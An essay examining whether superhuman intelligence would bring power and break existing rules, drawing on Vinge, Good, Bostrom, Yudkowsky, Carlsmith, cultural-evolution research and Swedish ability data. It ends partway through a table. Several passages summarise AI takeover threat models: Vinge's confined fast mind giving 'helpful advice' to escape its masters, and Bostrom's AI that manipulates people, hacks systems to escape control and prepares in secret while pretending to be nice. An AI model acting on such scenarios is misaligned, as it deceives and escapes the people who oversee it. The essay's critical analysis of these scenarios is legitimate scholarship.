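# Intelligence as the source of power in Singularity forecasts, and whether smarter-than-human minds could break existing rules

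## What the claim says about intelligence, power and rules

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human minds change the world so much that earlier rules and models no longer apply. Its best-known statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that the change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules" for humans, and that it might happen very fast. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

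The forecast assumes that intelligence is the source of human power, so a much smarter mind would have much more power and could get around rules that bind people today. Critics answer that power also requires experiments, machines, money, time and the cooperation of others, and that these same needs would slow the growth of intelligence.

### Vinge's reasoning

Vinge based his argument on the speed of problem-solving. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test variants in the world itself. Humans can simulate the results of their actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive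 within a century. Vinge also saw no reason why this faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter timescale.

Vinge separated two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of better quality, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what that would be like. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, so the gap between humans and animals is one of quality, and an argument from faster simulation supports only weak superhumanity. To suggest a similar gap in quality above humans, he relied on the comparison with animals, and he wrote of the period just after the Singularity, "I have only analogies to point to".

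A simulation in a head or a computer is faster than natural selection, but its results are only as good as its model of the world. Natural selection cannot go wrong by relying on a false model, because it tests organisms in the world itself.

### Good's machine and the black hole

The idea that smart machines would build smarter ones is older than Vinge's paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion", a run of rapid gains in which each system helps to build a more capable successor. The first ultraintelligent machine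 would therefore be the last invention that people needed to make. Good also said that human survival depends on building the machine early, according to a line in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*.

Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge thought this left out the most disturbing part. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

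Good's definition requires a machine to outperform the cleverest single person. But it takes firms and supply chains full of specialists to design modern computers, so a single machine could beat every individual engineer at every intellectual task and still get less done than the whole industry. Running many copies would close that gap, but the copies would need hardware, which Good's definition does not cover.

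The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined Good's loop with Vinge's point about forecasting. Its definition, quoted in a 2004 blog post titled *The Singularity Institute*, says the event is named after the singularity at the centre of a black hole, where the current model of physics breaks down. In the same way, "our model of the future breaks down" when it has to include smarter-than-human minds. The Institute added that technology comes from intelligence, so the effect would snowball.

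The comparison with physics is a modest one. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, describes an earlier singularity in the first simple model of the atom. That model treated the nucleus and the electrons as points, and it predicted an infinitely short distance and an infinitely strong attraction between them. Physicists took this as proof that the model was wrong, and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory, which has no such singularity. Atoms behaved the same throughout, so if the analogy holds, a Singularity is a failure of people's forecasts, and a better theory might repair it.

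The AI explainer *FAI FAQ draft* distinguishes three meanings of "Singularity": Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's limit on what humans can foresee, and accelerating technological change, which it links to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Any of these could happen without the others. An intelligence explosion might have fairly predictable results, and ordinary technology might become too hard to forecast even without a superhuman mind. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential. Without it, he expected only an excess of new technology that society would never properly absorb.

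### Keeping intelligence and power apart

Intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and planning. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even against resistance. A person can have much of one and little of the other, as a brilliant prisoner or a dull king does. The forecast is a claim about how far intelligence produces power, and nobody can test it if the answer is built into the definitions.

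Some popular definitions of intelligence make it true by definition that intelligence brings power. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 71 definitions and drew from them a single one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, "intelligence brings power" means that agents who are better at achieving goals are better at getting what they want. This is true but uninformative, and no evidence could count against it. Suppose a machine reasons better than any human but fails to get its way because nobody will lend it money or follow its instructions. That ought to count against the forecast, but under this definition it only shows that the machine was less intelligent than it seemed.

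Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute noticed the problem in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011). If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would be far more able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and no cleverer. His remedy was to divide by what the agent spends:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

Here "optimisation power" is the agent's ability to reach its goals across many environments. The formula can be rearranged so that optimisation power equals intelligence multiplied by resources, which means a mind with ten times the intelligence and a tenth of the resources achieves the same as before. This makes the claim clearer, but results are still part of the definition, so if resources stay fixed, more intelligence brings more power by arithmetic alone. A ratio measured at one level of resources also need not hold at another. For example,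 a planner with no money or staff may gain nothing from planning better.

*“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, an online essay, raises the same puzzle with a gift of a billion dollars, and adds that the money might raise intelligence after all by paying for education. The money would then be a cause of intelligence. The forecast also needs a causal link, but one that runs from intelligence to power.

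The word "strength" is a better model for how to use the word "intelligence". In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats "strength" as shorthand for many separate facts about who can lift what. The shorthand would be useless if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. But "strength" doesn't mean winning fights, so one can test how much it helps. Intelligence can be studied the same way, by measuring reasoning, learning and planning on their own and then checking whether the minds that score well get what they want.

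"Power" has had less scrutiny than "intelligence". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on the argument that AI systems would seek power, finds that few versions of the argument discuss power at any length. A leading theorem on the subject treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. A reader of both bodies of work can therefore infer "powerful" from "intelligent" without noticing that a step is missing. The paper also points out that an agent could seek power in this broad sense out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity.

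The distinction between intelligence and power is central to the case against superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), and use capability and power instead. The distinction can also support warnings about AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), high cognitive performance alone does not establish a path to catastrophe, but a system does not need to be broadly superior to cause one. Specialised abilities, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can make a system dangerous even if it is mediocre at much else.

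### Five kinds of rule

"All the previous rules" could refer to very different things, and cleverness helps against some of them much more than others.

| Kind of rule | Example | What would set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and proved limits | No signal travels faster than light; no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing, unless present physics is wrong or the assumptions of the proof do not apply |
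| Conjectured limits | The belief that some puzzles with quickly checkable answers have no quick method of solution (P ≠ NP) | A method or proof that shows the belief to be false |
| Engineering and economic regularities | Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip | New technology, new ways of organising work, or exhaustion of the old ones |
| Human-made rules | Laws, customs, contracts, passwords | Persuasion, evasion, force, or a failure to enforce them |
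| The forecaster's own models | A projection of the next century from the last one | Any change that the model left out |

Vinge's claim clearly applies to forecasters' models. He called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", and said that science-fiction writers felt an opaque wall across the future because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable.

The rules in the claim include human-made ones too. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version printed in the *Whole Earth Review* later in 1993, Vinge (1993) dropped the phrase "from the human point of view" and wrote of "all the human rules" instead of all the previous ones. "Human rules" might mean laws and customs, or whatever rules held during the human era, but the new wording makes it less likely that he meant the laws of physics.

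Vinge also argued that particular human-made rules would fail. A ban on building such machines would not work, he thought, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else builds them first. Rules built into the machine's mind would fail because any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. To show that physical confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Only the argument about confinement depends on a superior mind, because Vinge attributed the failure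 of bans and built-in rules to competition among humans.

Vinge's forecast of a million years' developments within a century would also break many engineering and economic regularities, but it depends on one of them, the steady improvement of computer hardware, continuing long enough for the others to break. He derived his thirty-year estimate from that trend. He acknowledged that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the machines of the early 1990s could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up". In a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) made this dependence explicit by basing three of his four scenarios on whether Moore's law collapses, levels off, or continues long enough to produce the Singularity. He considered the Singularity the most likely outcome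 short of disaster.

Vinge did not claim that the laws of physics or mathematical proofs would stop holding. Even when he imagined the most extravagant hopes coming true, he added that an immortal life might last only as long as people could make the universe survive. He did not address conjectured limits. His language was also milder by 2005 than in 1993. The USENIX talk describes "a place where the rules profoundly change", where nothing need become infinite and where later advances are less predictable than past ones. This is a much weaker claim than that no present model fits the future.

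### Bostrom's routes from intelligence to power

If intelligence and power are different things, anyone who believes that intelligence produces power needs to explain how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered the most detailed explanation. He started from a premise much like the Singularity Institute's. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that every invention and scientific theory has passed through the human intellect, and that brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the pace of civilisation. The second claim does not follow from the first. Every loaf passes through an oven, but a bakery that has run out of flour gains nothing from a bigger oven. Whether intelligence is the bottleneck, the input that holds back the whole process however plentiful the others become, is a separate question, and the answer may differ from one field to another.

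In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8*, gives them with their uses:

- Intelligence amplification, for raising its own intelligence.
- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do.
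- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and for escaping control.
- Technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Much of this list concerns resources. Bostrom proposed ways a clever mind might acquire money, machines and supporters, and did not suppose that it could do without them. He also thought that one skill could produce others, so that an AI good at AI research might give itself social skills it lacked.

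Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, whereas Good required only that a machine outdo any one person. By Bostrom's definition, an AI that out-hacks every human hacker, but not the world's defenders and their AI systems combined, has no hacking superpower. The earlier circularity can return here, because a mind with a superpower in "overcoming opposition" overcomes opposition by definition. The claim that skill at reasoning, learning and planning would develop into any of the six superpowers needs evidence.

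In the same chapter, Bostrom asked what abilities would let a "wise singleton" take over much of the accessible universe, and judged that present human intelligence would be enough. But a wise singleton is patient, careful about risks to its own existence and internally coordinated, and it has no opponents, who are most of what makes power hard to get.

### The forecast as a chain

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with researchers who build an AI that helps to improve itself. It becomes the main force behind its own improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally carries out its plan in the open. With the particular motives taken out, the Singularity forecast is a chain of four steps:

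1. Intelligence multiplies. AI systems build more capable successors, and the gains do not become harder to find faster than the systems improve, a condition that researchers express in growth equations.
2. Intelligence yields discoveries. The new minds find science and technology that people have not found, without long waits for experiments.
3. Intelligence gains control over people and machines. The minds obtain equipment, money and cooperation, against resistance if necessary. The philosopher Max More objected that a superintelligence would still depend on all of these.
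4. Control remakes the physical world. Factories, power plants and laboratories change so quickly that past economic experience is no longer a guide.

Different rules limit different uses of intelligence. Physics, proofs and conjectured limits constrain discovery. Laws and security barriers restrict control over people, and the regularities of engineering constrain efforts to rebuild the economy.

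The steps need not happen in this order, and some may be unnecessary. More intelligence may require more chips and electricity, in which case the first step has to wait for part of the fourth. People might hand an AI system authority that it would otherwise have to win, and a system that starts out capable enough has less need to improve itself. Because the steps depend on one another in these ways, multiplying four separately guessed probabilities does not give the probability of the whole forecast.

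Speed is a stricter condition, because Vinge's "blink of an eye" requires every necessary step to be fast. If designing a new kind of factory takes an hour but building it takes ten years, the whole process still takes about ten years.

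## The argument from humans and other animals

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people keep gorillas in zoos. According to Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*, human dominance comes from mental abilities rather than the body, since other animals are stronger and faster and have sharper senses, though researchers find it hard to determine which mental abilities are responsible. Believers in the Singularity argue that if a better brain put humans in charge of gorillas, a mind as far above humans as humans are above gorillas would be in charge of humans.

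### Minds before guns and money

The best-known version of the argument is *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He describes the world of five million years ago as an arms race of claws, shells, horns and venoms, in which each species kept to its niche and none had an ultimate weapon. The ancestors of humans had no claws, armour or venom, and an observer would have had good reasons to dismiss them. Their bodies could not produce the steel needed to cut stone, or the heat needed to melt steel. Their fingers were far too big to manipulate DNA. Evolving the ability to fly across continents would have taken them millions of years. Humans now do all of these things without having grown new organs for them.

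The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans began with no natural weapons and found no ready-made tools.
2. They now have powers that no other species has, such as spacecraft and nuclear weapons.
3. These powers arrived far too fast for the evolution of new bodily organs to explain them.
4. Human minds produced them, and produced guns and money as well.
5. So a much more intelligent artificial mind could gain great power even if it began without a body, weapons or money.

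Yudkowsky aimed the last two steps at particular objections. He wrote that people say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", and ask where an AI would get money, as if the first humans had found dollar bills in the forest. He also asked why an AI with an internet connection should need a programmer to build it a robot body before it could do anything interesting.

The argument from humans and other animals is a good answer to the claim that a mind's starting equipment limits what it can later acquire. But something that minds invented can still stop a mind. Locksmiths are no cleverer than burglars, yet locks keep most burglars out. A gun is the product of generations of work by chemists, miners and machinists, and that work gives its holder an advantage over a cleverer person without one. Money is even harder to reconcile with the argument's conclusion. As Yudkowsky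 himself pointed out, money exists only because people keep believing in it, and bees will not sell honey for an electronic transfer. A mind that wants money therefore has to get it from people or institutions that already recognise it, and they can refuse.

Yudkowsky also used "intelligence" very broadly. When people said that professional success takes more than intelligence, he replied that charisma resides in the brain, not the kidneys. That is true, but it makes "intelligence" cover everything a brain does, and a machine could reason far better than any human and have no charisma.

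### Carlsmith's caution and the 2025 book

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He began with the same observation, citing Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine as examples of human control over the environment. By intelligence he meant a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He explicitly excluded "achieving objectives", so his version does not make it true by definition that intelligence brings power. He also wrote that humans have their power collectively, and use these abilities within a culture and technology they inherit.

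His next premise is that the human brain is nowhere near any hard limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second, and optical signals are about a million times faster. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures compare components, and a computer would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a brain has about a hundred billion neurons working at once and one chip cycle accomplishes very little.

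Carlsmith concluded only that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", so people should expect dramatic effects and be extremely cautious. He called the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human with no education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. He added that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, although artificial agents could form groups too.

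Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, whose first chapter is called *Humanity's Special Power*. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains explains this, and they propose to call it intelligence without waiting for a precise definition, just as a forest fire can burn people whether or not they understand combustion.

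Yudkowsky and Soares hold that human intelligence is general. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. The supplement's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that humans in metal vehicles have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, though natural selection never favoured human ancestors for flying or deep diving. The entry *general intelligence* makes the same point using construction. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

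The forecast is that machines will have more of whatever sets humans apart from other animals. It is reasonable to name this quality before anyone can explain it, but nobody can check the forecast without knowing what it is. If it is skill at solving new problems, then a machine that solves them better has more of it. If it is a talent for absorbing what earlier generations worked out, then a mind's power also depends on how much there is to absorb. The fact that only humans win Nobel Prizes does not help to decide between the two, because for nearly all of our species' existence, humans with much the same brains as today's chemists could not have done prize-winning chemistry either.

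### The case for culture

The rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to until it includes techniques no individual could have invented in a lifetime. The writer David Chapman used it against the comparison with chimpanzees in his book *Better without AI*, which a reader quotes in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which he attributes to cultural evolution. The industrial revolution then increased human power enormously, almost certainly without any rise in innate intelligence.

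Chapman's date is too late. In *The cultural niche* (2011), the cultural evolution researchers Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write that people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. On the way to the Arctic they crossed a treeless steppe where the temperature stayed near −20 °C for months, which required tailored clothing, solid shelters and ways of making light and heat. Chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But the same researchers give Chapman some support for the period before people left Africa. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, they write that until recently human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that lack cultural learning.

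His point about the industrial revolution is harder to answer. A few generations is too short a time for brains to evolve much, so human power can grow many times over while innate intelligence stays the same. But skill at reasoning is only partly innate. Schools, written numbers and scientific methods make people better at it, so culture may have increased human power partly by making people more intelligent.

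Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* reports an emerging consensus that humanity's accomplishments come from learning knowledge and skills from other people. On this account, culture gave humans their large brains and intelligence, not the other way round. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes one way this could have happened, taken from a book by Joseph Henrich. Once people knew how to process food, their stomachs could shrink and their brains could grow, and bigger brains could hold more culture.

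### Toddlers against apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes at every kind of mental task. If the human advantage is a special ability to learn from others, young children should do better than apes on social tasks and about equally well on the rest. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia.

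Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and involved keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities, and understanding causes and tools. The other six were social, and included copying a solution, following a gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The researchers chose children of this age because they had been talking for about a year but had not yet learned to read or do arithmetic at school.

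| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling working tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

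The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general-intelligence explanation. They allowed that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts, because the children did better on three physical tasks that required judging causes. They acknowledged that humans had designed and run the tests, but found no sign that the apes' reactions to the testing situation had affected their social scores.

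The tie is less impressive than it looks, because the humans were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults would have done far better than either group. The experiment is about where human development starts, and it suggests that a child's first big advantage is in learning from other people. Learning is part of intelligence by Carlsmith's definition and most others, so the results are compatible with the view that minds are the source of human power. They count against the simpler view that all minds lie on one scale and that a human mind is a chimpanzee's with every ability strengthened.

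### Clever people who starved

Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. Their opponents include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that people reason about cause and effect and so devise tools, traps and poisons to suit wherever they live. If that were right, clever people should be able to work out how to live in a new place, and many historical cases test this prediction.

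In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, led two ships in search of the Northwest Passage. It was the best-equipped expedition Britain had ever sent to the polar regions, with a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the crews set out on foot, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog teams, and his crew survived.

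The sailors lacked a large body of connected, detailed knowledge. To hunt a seal in winter, a team had to find the breathing holes that seals keep open in the ice, and the snow had to be deep enough to muffle footsteps. A hunter opened a hole and smelled it to check that it was still in use. He felt its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it again with snow, and hung a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon, the boots and the soapstone lamp that burned the seal's fat all required equally detailed knowledge.

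Sometimes the locals themselves lost such knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their belongings. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them, even though their streams were full of char and their population was shrinking. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers grew again.

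Neither case is a clean experiment. Franklin's crews were large, frightened and hungry, while the Inuit of the region lived in small groups. Still, people of similar ability lived or died depending on what others had taught them, which is strong evidence against the idea that individual reasoning explains human success. It is much weaker evidence about minds beyond the human range, because everyone involved was human. Human intelligence was not enough to reinvent the kayak in forty years, but we cannot infer from this how long a much better mind would need. Amundsen's method also took intelligence, because he recognized what he did not know and found people who could teach him.

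### Power from technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer to speak of capability and power instead of intelligence, take a similar view of human history. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that modern humans differ little from ancestral humans in biology but greatly in knowledge, tools and technology, and are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. They conclude that human power comes from technology, and that a chart placing mice, chimpanzees, humans and AI on one ladder of intelligence is misleading.

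Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore let AI capability grow but prevent the systems from acquiring power. In the usual story of disaster, growing capability gives AI systems power, which leads to a loss of human control. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the step from capability to power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would have the right goals.

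Technology is a good explanation of why people today can do more than people ten thousand years ago, whose brains were much the same. It doesn't explain why chimpanzees have very little technology of their own. Comparing eras shows the effect of changing the culture while the mind stays nearly constant, and comparing species shows the effect of changing the mind. Both effects are very large, so neither comparison shows that the other factor is unimportant. The forecast depends on a third comparison, in which the culture stays the same and the mind becomes much better than human.

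Narayanan and Kapoor reject that comparison, seeing no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. On this view, every improvement in AI is also an improvement in people, which is fair as long as people direct the work and contribute to it. They acknowledge that in chess, the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few real-world tasks to be like this, because they think that the main human handicap is speed and that speed rarely matters. If they are wrong, people could remain partners in name while the AI made the decisions.

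### Replies to the cultural explanation

Culture depends on minds that can sustain it. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up surrounded by human culture, in close contact with human carers, and still learned very little by watching. Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that humans evolved from an ape that was already highly intelligent and made some use of cultural traditions. The explanation from culture therefore credits a different mental ability, learning from others instead of solving problems alone, and machines might surpass people at both.

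If the cultural explanation is right, machines may even have an advantage over humans. Several participants in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* note that language models train on far more text than any person could read. Turning a newborn into an expert takes 20 to 30 years, but a trained AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. A system expert in every field could apply a result from one field to another without waiting years for somebody to notice the connection. Such systems would be very unlikely to lose knowledge as the Polar Inuit did, because one surviving copy would preserve all their knowledge.

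Copying a system spreads what it already knows but adds nothing new. Boyd and colleagues describe cultural adaptation as a process that happens across whole populations over generations. After the Baffin Islanders reintroduced the kayak, the Polar Inuit took about half a century to turn its broad design into the slimmer one used elsewhere in western Greenland. A million identical copies might all make the same mistake unless their developers or their own experiences made them different. Today's systems also learned most of what they know from humans. One participant in the online discussion doubts that anyone could have built a good language model in 1950, even with enough computing power, because there was no internet for it to learn from.

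### One species

All these arguments rely on a single species, and other animals do not show the same pattern. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post its author calls "underinformed musings", looks for other cases of a smarter animal living alongside a less intelligent one. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees ought to have at least some power over the animals around them. But they share territory with leopards, which kill them fairly often, and they do not reshape the landscape to suit themselves. The post's author knew of no general rule that the smartest animal in a region controls it. Carlsmith's example of the mice supports the same conclusion.

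The pattern fits a threshold better. Below it, extra intelligence brings little power, and above it a species can take over the planet. This would explain how a brain only three times the size of a chimpanzee's could have such large effects. Nobody has established what the threshold was, but participants in the discussion suggest language, accumulated knowledge, cooperation in large groups, weapons better than any animal's claws, and shelter with stored food.

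The forecast depends on whether AI could cross a threshold like the one that separated humans from other animals. One participant argues that it could not, because a species either accumulates culture or does not. Humans already do, so AI could only do it faster, and it could never stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think another threshold is possible. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that there may be a dozen candidates for a "missing piece" that would separate one AI from the rest as humanity separated from other animals, including the ability to build smarter AI. They add that their case for danger does not depend on thresholds. Without one, the comparison with chimpanzees gives them much less support.

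If we plotted power against intelligence for every species, mice, leopards and chimpanzees would lie close to the bottom, and humans would be a single point far above them. A curve that jumps once and then levels off would fit these points, as would one that keeps climbing or one that jumps again a little above the human level. The human case is good evidence that a mind can gain enormous power from a weak start, given culture and tens of thousands of years. But it provides almost no evidence about the shape of the curve above the human point, so confident claims about that part need other evidence.

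The starting conditions also differ. Early humans spread through a world in which no other species had technology to defend itself. An AI system starts in a world where people already own the land, the weapons and the power stations, and can use other AI systems to protect what they own. But an AI system also starts with most of what humanity has written down, whereas the first humans had to discover everything for themselves.

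## Whether intelligence makes up for a weak position

An AI system starts out weak in a world that people already own. Clever people without money or office also start out weak, as do chess engines that begin a game without a queen. The human and chess cases provide some evidence of how much intelligence can do from a weak position.

### Patel on authority

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, much as Legg and Hutter do. Someone then asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead. He wrote that "the physicists are not running the world," so if intelligence means something more like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have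 the most of it.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go mislead people about this, because people designed them to reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers currently make AI smarter by training it on tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks has much to do with power.

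Patel also argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals, citing the economist Garett Jones. IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel attributes this to spillovers, since smarter societies save more, cooperate more, and can organise work as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Wealth may explain part of the national correlation, because rich countries can afford better schools, and schooling raises test scores.

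A president's authority explains what they can do in office, but not how they got there. If intelligent people win office more often than others, then authority is one way intelligence leads to power. Sweden has a measure of intelligence taken before people gained power, which is needed to find out how often this happens.

### Swedish men tested at eighteen

For decades Sweden conscripted nearly all its young men, and the military tested them before they served, usually at 18. A written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men to judge qualities like emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. Scores ran from 1 to 9, and the top 4% on the written test got a 9. Researchers have linked these scores to the men's later jobs and earnings. Because the men were tested before their careers,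 later success cannot have raised their scores.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive ability scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Over most of the wage range, men who earned more had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reported a similar result for prestige, with differences between doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament unrelated to their cognitive ability.

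*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a response to the study, finds that the relationship instead gets steeper near the top, both for the earnings of men with a given ability and for the ability of men with given earnings. The plateau is therefore in dispute and shouldn't be given much weight by itself. But two other Swedish studies looked directly at people who run companies and governments.

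Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), studied 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (one with assets above 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test and 92% in the interview, and he was taller than 74%. When the researchers combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive, he ranked above 95% of men, while his pay was higher than that of 99.9%.

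About 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company head had gone into management, more than a hundred for each man who reached the top of a large company. The gap therefore can't be explained by some clever men not wanting to run a company. If boards had chosen by these traits alone, they would have picked men who scored much higher. The traits also explain little of the pay, since heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after the researchers adjusted for the traits. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

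Politicians hold power more directly. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched military test scores to candidates for the Swedish parliament and municipal councils. The councils matter because municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. The average man scored 5.1 on the written test and 5.3 for leadership, which psychologists rated only in men who scored at least 5 on the written test.

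| Men in each occupation | Written test | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who did not win a seat | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
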